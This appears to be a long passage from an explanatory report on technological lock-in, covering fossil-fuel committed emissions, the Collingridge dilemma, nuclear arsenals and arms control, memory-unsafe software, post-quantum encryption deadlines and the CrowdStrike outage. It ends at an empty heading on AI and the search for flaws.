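Habits are easier to change when people's circumstances change. In a study of 14,000 residents of Brussels, people who had recently moved were more likely to apply for energy subsidies than people who had been in the same home for over three years. In another study, researchers gave drivers a free bus pass for a month, and the drivers were still using buses more often a month after it expired. Longer-term effects are less certain. A review of 77 studies of attempts to change travel behaviour judged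 fewer than a fifth methodologically strong, and only half of those found a reduction in car use.

Some habits are shared by a whole society. Offices in many climates are heated and cooled to about 22°C, although people can be comfortable across a wider range. Computers and other electronic equipment helped to establish this standard, and people then built and furnished offices to suit it. Motorists in Germany have strongly resisted speed limits on the autobahn, and in 1995 the United States abandoned the national limit of 55 miles per hour that it had introduced to save fuel.

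Nobody knows how long behavioural lock-in usually lasts. Williamson thought that cultural norms change over centuries, but attitudes to smoking and family size have changed much faster. Seto and colleagues found very little evidence on the persistence of habits, and most of it concerned transport. The case for treating behaviour as a separate type of lock-in is therefore weaker than the case for infrastructure, because researchers can count equipment and estimate its remaining life.

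### Committed emissions

Committed emissions are the CO2 that existing equipment will release if its owners run it in the usual way until the end of its expected life. For a power plant, the calculation is

committed emissions = capacity × hours in a year × utilisation × emissions per MWh × years of life remaining

If a new 1 GW (1,000 MW) coal plant produces 55 percent of the electricity it could by running at full power all year, and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh), it generates about 4.8 million MWh a year. It emits about 4.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or 173 million tonnes over 40 years. Six such plants would emit slightly more than a billion tonnes, or 1 gigatonne (Gt), close to Seto and colleagues' figure of 1 Gt for every 6 GW of new coal capacity. Gas emits about half as much, at 1 Gt for every 12 GW.

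The assumed lifetime matters a great deal:

| Assumed lifetime | New 1 GW coal plant in this example | All existing power plants, as cited by Seto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 87 million tonnes | 98 Gt |
| 40 years | 173 million tonnes | 307 Gt |
| 60 years | 260 million tonnes | 578 Gt |

Doubling the lifetime from 20 to 40 years doubles the new plant's total but triples the total for existing plants. A 15-year-old plant has five years left under the shorter assumption and 25 under the longer one.

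Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, applied this method to the whole world. They used the ages of power plants, road vehicles and other equipment, and the expected life of each type, to estimate that existing equipment would emit 496 Gt of CO2 (range 282 to 701 Gt) between 2010 and 2060 and cause average warming of 1.3°C. Power plants accounted for nearly half of the emissions. If the world had then stopped building fossil-fuel equipment, it might have kept warming below 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris Agreement.

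Owners built much more equipment. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) estimates committed emissions from existing equipment at about 658 Gt. China accounted for around 41 percent of this, the United States for 9 percent and the European Union, then including Britain, for 7 percent. Power plants proposed or under construction would add another 188 Gt, with a range of 37 to 427 Gt.

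They compared these figures with the remaining carbon budget, the CO2 that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. For a 50 to 66 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget was between 420 and 580 Gt, less than existing equipment was likely to emit. Existing and proposed equipment together, at 846 Gt, would use perhaps two thirds of the budget for 2°C. Emissions since then have shrunk the 1.5°C budget.

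"Committed" is a slightly misleading word, since owners can close a plant early or run it less. The estimates show what would happen if people treated their equipment as they have in the past. They also omit some sources of lock-in, such as street layouts and a coal company's political influence, because these have no expected lifetime to put into the formula.

### What the lock-in leaves for later

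If existing equipment emits 658 Gt of CO2, it will exceed the budget for 1.5°C by roughly 80 to 240 Gt. To stay within the limit, people would have to close plants early, run them less, capture their emissions, or take an equal amount of CO2 out of the air and store it (carbon removal). Spread over fifty years, the excess is 1.6 to 4.8 Gt a year, about what 360 to 1,100 plants like the one in the example emit.

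Relying on carbon removal also makes later generations depend on another technology. They would have to build the industry, find places to store the carbon and pay for decades of work that yields a more stable climate but no product to sell. If removal cost more than planned, the coal would already have been burned. Capturing CO2 at the plant avoids some of this problem, but it also keeps the plant, its mine and its supply railway in business.

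Long-lived equipment seriously constrains the options for limiting warming, but by one study's estimates, delaying emission cuts constrains them much more. The study, cited by Seto and colleagues, estimated how much CO2 each dollar of future economic growth could produce if warming was to stay below 2°C. In half of its scenarios, the limit was between 33 and 73 grams, compared with a world average of 360 grams at the time. Adding a year to the life of existing equipment lowered the limit by 1 to 1.5 grams, while starting emission cuts a year later lowered it by 20 to 50 grams.

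### Why lock-in is not permanent

Unruh thought that lock-in could delay the replacement of fossil fuels but not prevent it, and he pointed out that lighting had moved from whale oil to gas and then to electricity. But with climate change, the delay causes much of the damage, because CO2 builds up in the atmosphere in the meantime.

The increasing returns that helped fossil fuels have also helped their competitors. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper largely because manufacturers made more of them, learned from experience and built larger factories. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent, five doublings bring it down to 33 percent of the original and ten bring it down to 11 percent.

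In Germany, this process began with politics. Support for renewable energy grew after the Chernobyl accident, and a law on feeding renewable power into the grid gave people an incentive to invest. The new renewable energy companies then formed an industry that could lobby for itself. After traditional power companies failed to overturn the policy, investors became more confident and renewables grew faster. The same feedbacks can hold back further progress in clean technology. Seto and colleagues note that perovskite, a material that might make better and cheaper solar cells than silicon, received little American federal research funding compared with silicon, which already dominated the market.

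Owners can also retire plants early. *‘Committed’ CO2 emissions jeopardize international climate goals, UCI-led study finds* (Bell, 2019) reports that fossil-fuel power plants would have to close after 25 years, about 15 years ahead of schedule, to keep warming to 1.5°C. For the 1 GW plant in the example, this would prevent 65 million tonnes of emissions. With the invented costs used earlier, replacing its output would cost an extra $35 per megawatt-hour, or about $2.5 billion over the 15 years. That extra cost would disappear if the full cost of new power, including any storage or backup, fell to $35 per megawatt-hour. The owner would owe any remaining construction debt whether or not the plant ran. Tong and colleagues expected the cheapest early closures to be in electricity and industry, if affordable alternatives existed.

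The political scientist Kathleen Thelen objected that accounts of path dependence treat the first choice as too accidental and the later path as too fixed. In politics, early choices often reflect an existing balance of power, and the losers are still there afterward. They may wait for a better moment, find new allies or learn to use the winners' institutions for their own purposes. Researchers in this tradition also describe gradual change, in which people add new rules to old ones or reinterpret existing rules to serve new goals.

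Her objection fits the fossil-fuel case well. The American highway lobby did not arise by accident, and Germany's renewable energy industry grew while the old power companies were still opposing it. Her objection also means that a country that starts on a cleaner path may not stay on it. Some American states, including Nevada, later withdrew support for solar power or electric cars, and companies and households that had invested in them began to reverse those investments.

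## Why dangers are often recognised after control has become costly

The engineers who built the first coal-fired power stations in the 1880s had no reason to think about the climate. By the time governments accepted that carbon dioxide was dangerous, most of the world's energy came from fossil fuels. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this as a general problem with technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. He argued that while a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and that by the time they can see those effects, "control has become costly and slow".

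Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little about a technology early on and have too little control over it later. These two problems have different causes. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which concerned what makes each problem worse.

### Missing knowledge

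A new technology is hard to assess partly because its design is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology's effects become evident only as people turn it into products, use it on a large scale and fit it into social and economic life. Some harms, such as traffic jams, do not exist when only a few people use the technology, so they cannot be measured at that stage.

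Other gaps in knowledge are avoidable. Collingridge thought experts tend to be too optimistic about technologies when large organisations and governments commission their work. A few experts can also dominate a field. Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Secrecy and unequal funding make such errors harder to find, since critics may have neither the data nor the money to check.

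Forecasts can also make a mistake hard to detect. Energy planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Demand then rises with supply, as in Unruh's account of electricity, and the forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. The planners never find out whether a smaller system or more efficient equipment would have served people just as well.

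### Missing control

Collingridge used "control cost" to mean the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. It rises with entrenchment, his word for roughly what economists call lock-in. He also found that it is high for technologies that come in large units, take a long time to build, need much capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. If a plant takes ten years to build, a fault that appears in its second year of operation may already be present in every plant ordered in the previous twelve years.

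Competition also makes control harder. Firms or countries racing to improve one design stop exploring alternatives, and whoever pauses to fix a problem may fall behind.

A rough sum shows how the two shortages combine:

cost of a mistake = yearly harm × (years to notice + years to correct) + control cost

Suppose a technology does $1 billion of harm a year, people take 20 years to notice the harm and another 10 to correct it, and the remedy costs $15 billion. The mistake then costs $45 billion. Noticing the harm ten years earlier would save $10 billion, and probably more, because the technology would be less entrenched and the remedy cheaper.

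### When the dilemma does not apply

Sometimes people can foresee the harm. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and some warned against adding it to petrol in the 1920s. Oil companies added it anyway, and most countries took half a century or more to stop them. The Collingridge dilemma is a poor excuse here, because the knowledge was available and governments did not act on it. Collingridge thought that people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even without detailed knowledge of the new technology.

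In other cases the harm comes as a surprise but the remedy is affordable. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators for about forty years before chemists suggested in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. Chemical companies found substitutes, and owners could switch when their refrigerators and air conditioners wore out.

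Some critics think Collingridge divided a technology's life too sharply into an early stage and a late one. Much of the useful work may happen in between, when engineers have something to test but customers do not yet depend on it. The dilemma also assumes that somebody can control the technology at the start. A national government can ban a food additive before it goes on sale, but no single government could control the atomic bomb for the whole world.

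### The bomb in 1945 and 1946

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a paper in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses the atomic bomb to explain how people adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then become locked into it. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Building on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, the paper argues that nuclear weapons were not treated this way when it might have done the most good.

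After Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. But there was no consensus that the bomb endangered humanity's future or justified measures on that scale. According to the paper, President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Neither plan took effect,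 and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Both of Collingridge's shortages affected these talks. Everyone knew that one bomb could destroy a city, but nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful, or put a warhead on a missile that could cross an ocean. Scientists first published calculations in 1983 suggesting that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool much of the planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. By then the two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

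Control of nuclear weapons was also missing, even though they were new. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and could have dismantled them quickly, but it could not make sure that nobody else would build any. The bomb was therefore a harder case than the one Collingridge described, because early control took few material resources but still required rivals to trust each other.

### Doctrines, industries and alliances

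By the usual estimates, the world's stockpile grew from those nine bombs to a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. The United States and Russia own about 87 percent of today's total, according to The Loop's *Europe is too late to play the nuclear game*.

As the stockpiles grew, governments built their defence policies around deterrence, the threat to retaliate so severely that nobody would attack. The United States stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe to offset larger Soviet armies. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection and did not build their own bombs. An American president who wanted to give up nuclear weapons would now have to do much more than dismantle warheads, because some allies might arm themselves if nothing replaced that protection.

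Whole industries, including laboratories, plutonium plants and shipyards, also came to depend on nuclear weapons. These industries can influence policy in areas where few people would expect it. Cox et al. (2016) argue that Britain's commitment to civil nuclear power makes sense only if one also considers its wish to keep the skills for building nuclear submarines. They found no mention of this motive in the literature on British energy policy. They call the arrangement a "deep incumbency complex" and say it needs no conspiracy, because many organisations pursuing their own interests can together produce the same result.

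Walker (2020) uses "embeddedness" to describe how nuclear weapons have become part of the states that own them. He wants people to describe this plainly so that officials cannot hide behind vague promises of eventual disarmament. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues more broadly that the liberal international order has put maintaining the nuclear order ahead of removing the threat. Both arguments fit the second half of the dilemma. Governments have understood for decades what a nuclear war would do, but they keep the weapons because giving them up looks too difficult or dangerous.

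### A danger that lasts as long as the condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a danger of this kind a state risk, meaning one that comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk, by contrast, comes from passing through a change and ends when the change is complete. Living under nuclear deterrence is a state risk. *Macrosecuritisation failure* raises the possibility that advanced AI is one too, if keeping it safe turns out to be a continuing task rather than a problem engineers solve once.

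If the annual probability of nuclear war is *q* and stays the same, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Annual risk | Over 4 years | Over 25 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0004% | 0.0025% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows the annual probability of nuclear war, but Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks it is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At one in a hundred, a president who does nothing about the danger still has about a 96 percent chance of finishing a four-year term without a nuclear war. A serious attempt at disarmament would take years and use up political support, and voters might never know whether it had prevented anything. Each president can therefore reasonably leave the problem to the next, but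 if they all do so for a century, nuclear war becomes more likely than not.

A whole generation may have the same incentive. Rendall notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in modern times. Suppose, for illustration, that without nuclear weapons such a war has a 2 percent chance of starting each year and kills 50 million people. Nuclear deterrence prevents all of these wars but carries a 1 percent annual chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion. Over any 25 years, the chance of peace is 78 percent with the weapons and 60 percent without them. But average deaths are ten times higher with the weapons, at 10 million a year against 1 million.

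Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded" good, because present generations benefit while later ones bear much of the expected harm. Arthur's adopters likewise left people not yet born out of their calculations. The death toll in the example also omits the damage a nuclear war could do to the climate and living world for everyone who came afterwards.

Rendall goes further and says that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. This follows from the formula only if *q* stays above some fixed level. If the annual risk began at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be about 18 percent. Rendall accepts that political or technological change could reduce the danger in this way, and he wants governments to gain time for such change.

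### What the public thinks

Rendall's survey evidence counts against the idea that people put off dealing with nuclear war because they expect to die before it happens. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their own chance of being affected by a nuclear attack at close to 50 percent. In Russian polls between 2015 and 2018, at least three quarters of respondents agreed that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction.

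Few people treat nuclear war as an urgent political issue. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire found a similar pattern among their students in the 1980s. Although 44 percent saw at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000, only 12 percent were involved in any issue directly related to the arms race. More than half were active in other social and political causes.

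Another team in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger to the country. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems now. Respondents also felt they could do nothing about it. Americans and Russians tend to favour disarmament by all nuclear states but doubt it is feasible, largely because they expect other countries to block it.

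These polls probably exaggerate how much people worry. In one European survey, 80 percent agreed at least partly that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, but 39 percent agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it. Asking about nuclear war may create some of the fear. Even so, the surveys are evidence against the idea that the public is calmly leaving the danger to later generations. Helplessness and the lack of a deadline explain the answers better. Under either explanation, governments face little pressure.

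Rare disasters are also hard to imagine and to compare. In one experiment, when one war killed eight times as many people as another, participants judged it to be only twice as large. Nuclear war is especially hard to imagine because few people alive remember Hiroshima. In 2019, about a quarter of young Russians could not name any time a country had used nuclear weapons.

### Stopping solar geoengineering

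*Macrosecuritisation failure* compares nuclear deterrence with solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. The particles would fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer and would go on building up if governments used the cooling as a reason to keep burning fossil fuels.

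Suppose aircraft sprayed reflective particles into the stratosphere, masking 0.2°C of new warming every decade. After fifty years, the spraying would be masking a full degree. If it then stopped for good, much of that warming would return within about ten years, leaving farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt. Scientists call this termination shock. The danger would grow each decade and the spraying would become harder to give up, but the chance of a breakdown in any given year might stay low enough for governments to ignore.

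In both cases people would reduce a frequent problem, such as war or heat, by accepting a small annual chance of a much larger one. The two dangers could also combine, because a nuclear war or a severe pandemic might ground the aircraft.

The comparison has limits. A short interruption would do little harm, since the particles already in the air would keep reflecting sunlight for months, and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready to resume spraying. Governments could also use the spraying to gain time while they cut emissions, then phase it out slowly. No country depends on geoengineering yet, and people have foreseen termination shock before adopting the technology. The first half of the dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing harms early, is therefore already weaker than it was for the bomb.

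### The case for deterrence

Great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since 1945, and many scholars partly credit nuclear weapons. If they are right, disarmament could bring back the kind of war that twice killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) asks whether the United States could still deter Russian aggression in Europe if it destroyed its own arsenal. It also notes that in 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty. His mistake is a good reason to be wary of confident predictions of disaster.

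The long peace between nuclear powers is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the annual risk of nuclear war were 1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be 46 percent. At 0.1 percent it would be 93 percent, and at 5 percent only about 2 percent. The record makes very high estimates of the risk implausible, but it doesn't show that the risk is low enough to live with for centuries. It also doesn't show that deterrence kept the peace, since great-power wars are rare anyway and their absence could be partly chance. European Leadership Network's *Reconsidering nuclear deterrence* notes that there are few facts to settle such questions, because countries have so little experience of using these weapons in war.

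There is better evidence that governments can reverse course. The number of nuclear warheads fell from 70,000 to 12,000, a drop of more than 80 percent, and much of this came when the Cold War ended and the reasons for such large arsenals weakened. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled all of them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

South Africa's weapons were easier to give up than most. Because the programme was small and secret, no allies and few careers depended on it. The government's fear of Soviet-backed forces in the region was also fading. The American and Russian cuts were far larger, but they left deterrence in place. They probably did more to limit the damage from a war than to make one less likely. It has therefore proved much easier to cut the number of warheads than to end reliance on them.

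### Arms control in 2026

The treaties that limited these arsenals have since ended. *Framing the Bomb* dates a "Third Nuclear Age" from 2019, when the treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles ended. The last remaining treaty, New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and had provided for on-site inspections.

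Russia had offered to keep the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Washington showed no interest because it did not want to limit its own forces while China was enlarging its arsenal. The United States wants China in any new agreement. Russia wants negotiators to take account of British and French weapons as well, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT. France announced in March that it would increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

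Accounts differ on whether anything informal replaced the treaty. In February, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant, the two countries have no arms control treaties or unwritten understandings for the first time since the 1970s, and are not discussing new ones. A few Cold War agreements survive, such as a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war, but they do not limit weapons.

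In November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, where they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. A new treaty would now have to satisfy at least three governments and be renewed or replaced when it expired. The weapons have no expiry date, and factories and laboratories exist to maintain them.

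## How old software and encryption choices affect present security

The programming languages and encryption methods that people chose in the 1970s suited the computers and users of the time. Their dangers were less obvious than those of nuclear weapons, which people could see in pictures of Hiroshima. Billions of devices now depend on these languages and methods, but they offer little protection against attackers their designers had no reason to expect, and a weakness in one of them can expose a large share of those devices at once.

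### Memory errors and the spread of C

A program stores its data in numbered slots in the computer's memory. If it sets aside 100 slots for a name and accepts a 200-letter name without checking the length, it will write the extra letters over whatever is in the next 100 slots. Another common error is to keep using a slot after releasing it for something else. Memory errors often just crash the program, but an attacker who chooses the input carefully may be able to steal data or take control of the machine.

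Dennis Ritchie created C at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, mainly for writing the Unix operating system. C leaves programmers to check array lengths themselves, which kept programs small and fast on machines with very little memory. Most users of those machines were colleagues with no wish to break them. Programmers could also move C programs between different makes of computer fairly easily, which helped Unix spread through universities. C++, which Bjarne Stroustrup began in 1979, added features but could still use most existing C code. Later operating systems let other programs use their services through C interfaces, so C became more useful as more people adopted it.

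The internet then let strangers reach these machines. Programmers learned of the danger early, in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers partly by means of a memory error, disrupted perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 or so machines then online. Java, released in 1995, checks memory automatically, but it does much of this work while the program runs, which makes it a poor choice for the core of an operating system. People who wrote operating systems had no widely used memory-safe alternative until Rust reached its first stable version in 2015. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs and is about as fast as C.

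The industry usually estimates that memory errors cause about 70 percent of security flaws in large programs written in these languages. Google (2024) reports that they caused 76 percent of the flaws in Android, its operating system for phones, in 2019. Memory errors also tend to be more severe than other flaws, and attackers are more likely to use them.

### What happened when Google changed only the new code

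Rewriting all of Android would have been very expensive, so Google left most of the old code alone. From about 2019, its programmers shifted new work to Rust and other memory-safe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors caused 24 percent of Android's security flaws in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Google.

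The method works because most flaws are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, and if the average flaw lasts λ years, the share still there after *t* years is

share remaining = *e*^(−*t*/λ)

When Google simulated the change, it assumed that a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average. At that rate, if a program has 1,000 hidden memory flaws and programmers add no more, 135 remain after five years and 18 after ten. An independent study of open-source software found that flaws last longer, and its figures imply that about 290 would remain after five years and 87 after ten. Either way, the old code becomes much safer without anyone replacing it. This is unusually good news for a locked-in technology, because most of the switching cost lay in the old code.

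Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. Its C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws, but that could hardly explain a more than thousandfold difference. Programmers also had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often. These are Google's own figures, and a company with fewer Rust experts might do less well.

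Old code can still make devices insecure, especially those that no longer receive updates. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical memory error in the part of Android that makes preview images. An attacker could exploit it without the user tapping anything. The file containing the error dates from 2017, although nobody has said when the error itself appeared. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that 43.6 percent of active Android devices run versions too old to get the fix. Google had not confirmed that those versions contain the error, or that anyone had used it in an attack. If they do contain it, their owners may have to replace their phones to be protected.

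### Why a quantum computer would break today's encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. Websites, banks and messaging services use it. In RSA, a method from 1977, the owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. The product usually has 617 digits, and no known method lets ordinary computers factor it in a useful length of time. The newer elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem that is also too hard for ordinary computers.

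In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems. His method for factoring looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat. Halfway through this cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours usually only share a factor with the number being factored, and sometimes one has to start again with a different number in place of 7. A quantum computer can quickly find the length of the cycle for a 617-digit number, but an ordinary computer has no fast way to do this.

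About a year before Netscape released the encryption that made shopping on the web practical, Shor showed that a quantum computer could break RSA. Choosing RSA was still reasonable, because nobody knew how to build a useful quantum computer and the best-known alternative, from 1978, needed far larger keys. The web then came to rely on RSA and, later, elliptic curves.

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break these methods, but estimates of how large one would need to be have fallen quickly. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are prone to errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. The estimates below are in physical qubits.

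| Year of estimate | Encryption | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA | superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA | superconducting | under 1 million | several days |
| 2026 | elliptic curve | superconducting | under 500,000 | minutes |
| 2026 | RSA | superconducting, with harder wiring | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| 2026 | RSA | individual atoms | about 13,000 | several days or more |

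The lowest qubit estimates depend on the most ambitious assumptions. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) judges the machine with half a million qubits more feasible than the one with under 100,000, because the smaller machine would need much more complicated connections between qubits. *Brace for impact* (2025) notes that the machine that uses individual atoms as qubits would run slowly.

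The estimates fell mainly because researchers improved the theoretical methods, so the threat can become more immediate without any visible advance in hardware. Some of that progress may also be secret. The researchers who produced the elliptic-curve estimate withheld their design and published only a mathematical proof of its claimed properties, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Within months, another group published a comparable construction for the main step.

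### Standards and deadlines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and issued the first three standards in August 2024. One, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a secret key. The other two are for digital signatures, which show who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. The change mainly affects public-key methods. The encryption used on the message itself after both sides have a key can mostly stay.

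In October 2026 NIST finalised its timetable for retiring the old, quantum-vulnerable methods in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). It will "deprecate" them after 2030, meaning organisations may still use them at their own risk, and its standards will no longer allow them after 2035. A June executive order requires the most sensitive federal systems to adopt new ways of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). Equipment that the United States buys for national security systems must comply from January 2027. Australia plans to finish its transition by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, and Britain's target is 2035.

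Past changes of encryption have taken 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. An organisation has to find out where it uses the old methods, wait for its suppliers to update their products, and check that the new products work with everything else. Signature size is another obstacle. A signature made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new standards, takes 2,420 bytes, against 384 for a common form of RSA. The difference will hardly affect a web browser, but Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, warned that it could be a serious problem for satellite navigation and for cars that exchange short radio messages.

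### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can copy an encrypted message today, store it, and read it when a suitable quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Changing the encryption later does not protect messages that have already been copied.

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to change the encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old methods. The last message under the old encryption goes out *y* years from now and must stay secret for another *x* years. Some messages are therefore at risk if

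*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years (*x*), switching to quantum-resistant encryption will take 8 years (*y*), and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption will arrive in 12 years (*z*). A message sent a year from now is safe because it only needs to stay secret until year 11. Messages sent between years 2 and 8 are at risk because they use the old encryption and must stay secret past year 12. Those six years are the amount by which *x* + *y* (18) exceeds *z* (12).

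Nobody knows *z*. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) puts mainstream estimates at five to twenty years, while The National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and some others in the industry say it could happen as early as 2029. The table shows *z* − *x*, the number of years left to finish the change. "Too late" means that some messages already sent are at risk.

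| Data must stay secret for | Machine arrives in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 years | too late | 0 | 10 |
| 25 years | too late | too late | too late |

If this transition takes as long as earlier ones, it will finish between 2034 and 2044. In that case, only data that needs to stay secret for a short time would be reasonably safe. Even if the federal deadline of 2030 is met, data sent on the last day before it that must stay secret for ten years will be safe only if no such machine exists until the end of 2040.

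Signatures are mostly less urgent, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to forge a login that has already happened. The exception is equipment, such as a satellite or an industrial controller, that cannot change how it checks updates. For such equipment, *x* is its remaining life.

The inequality shows whether some data could be exposed, but not how much harm would follow. The attacker must have copied the message, and early quantum computers may be slow. Many websites now agree on a new key for each connection, so an attacker would have to break each recorded conversation separately. A machine that needed a month per key could decrypt about a dozen conversations a year, and its owner would presumably choose state secrets over shopping orders. A machine that needed only minutes per key would endanger far more people.

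### The CrowdStrike failure

Shared software can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of a break-in. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and some television channels went off the air. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

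The update required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it made a memory error by reading outside the list, and crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier updates never made real use of the twenty-first item. The crash stopped the whole computer because Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system.

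Microsoft partly blamed a 2009 agreement with the European Commission, under which it gives other makers of security software the same access to Windows as its own products have. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements and had never raised the issue. If Microsoft's account is right, a rule meant to protect competition was still keeping a technical risk in place fifteen years later.

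CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up properly to receive the fix. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode and delete a file, often after entering a 48-digit recovery key. About 97 percent of the affected systems were working again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its rivals and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

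The 8.5 million computers were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals, which had bought Falcon to protect themselves. Each had made a sensible choice without being able to see how many other essential services would fail at the same time.

### How AI has changed the search for flaws

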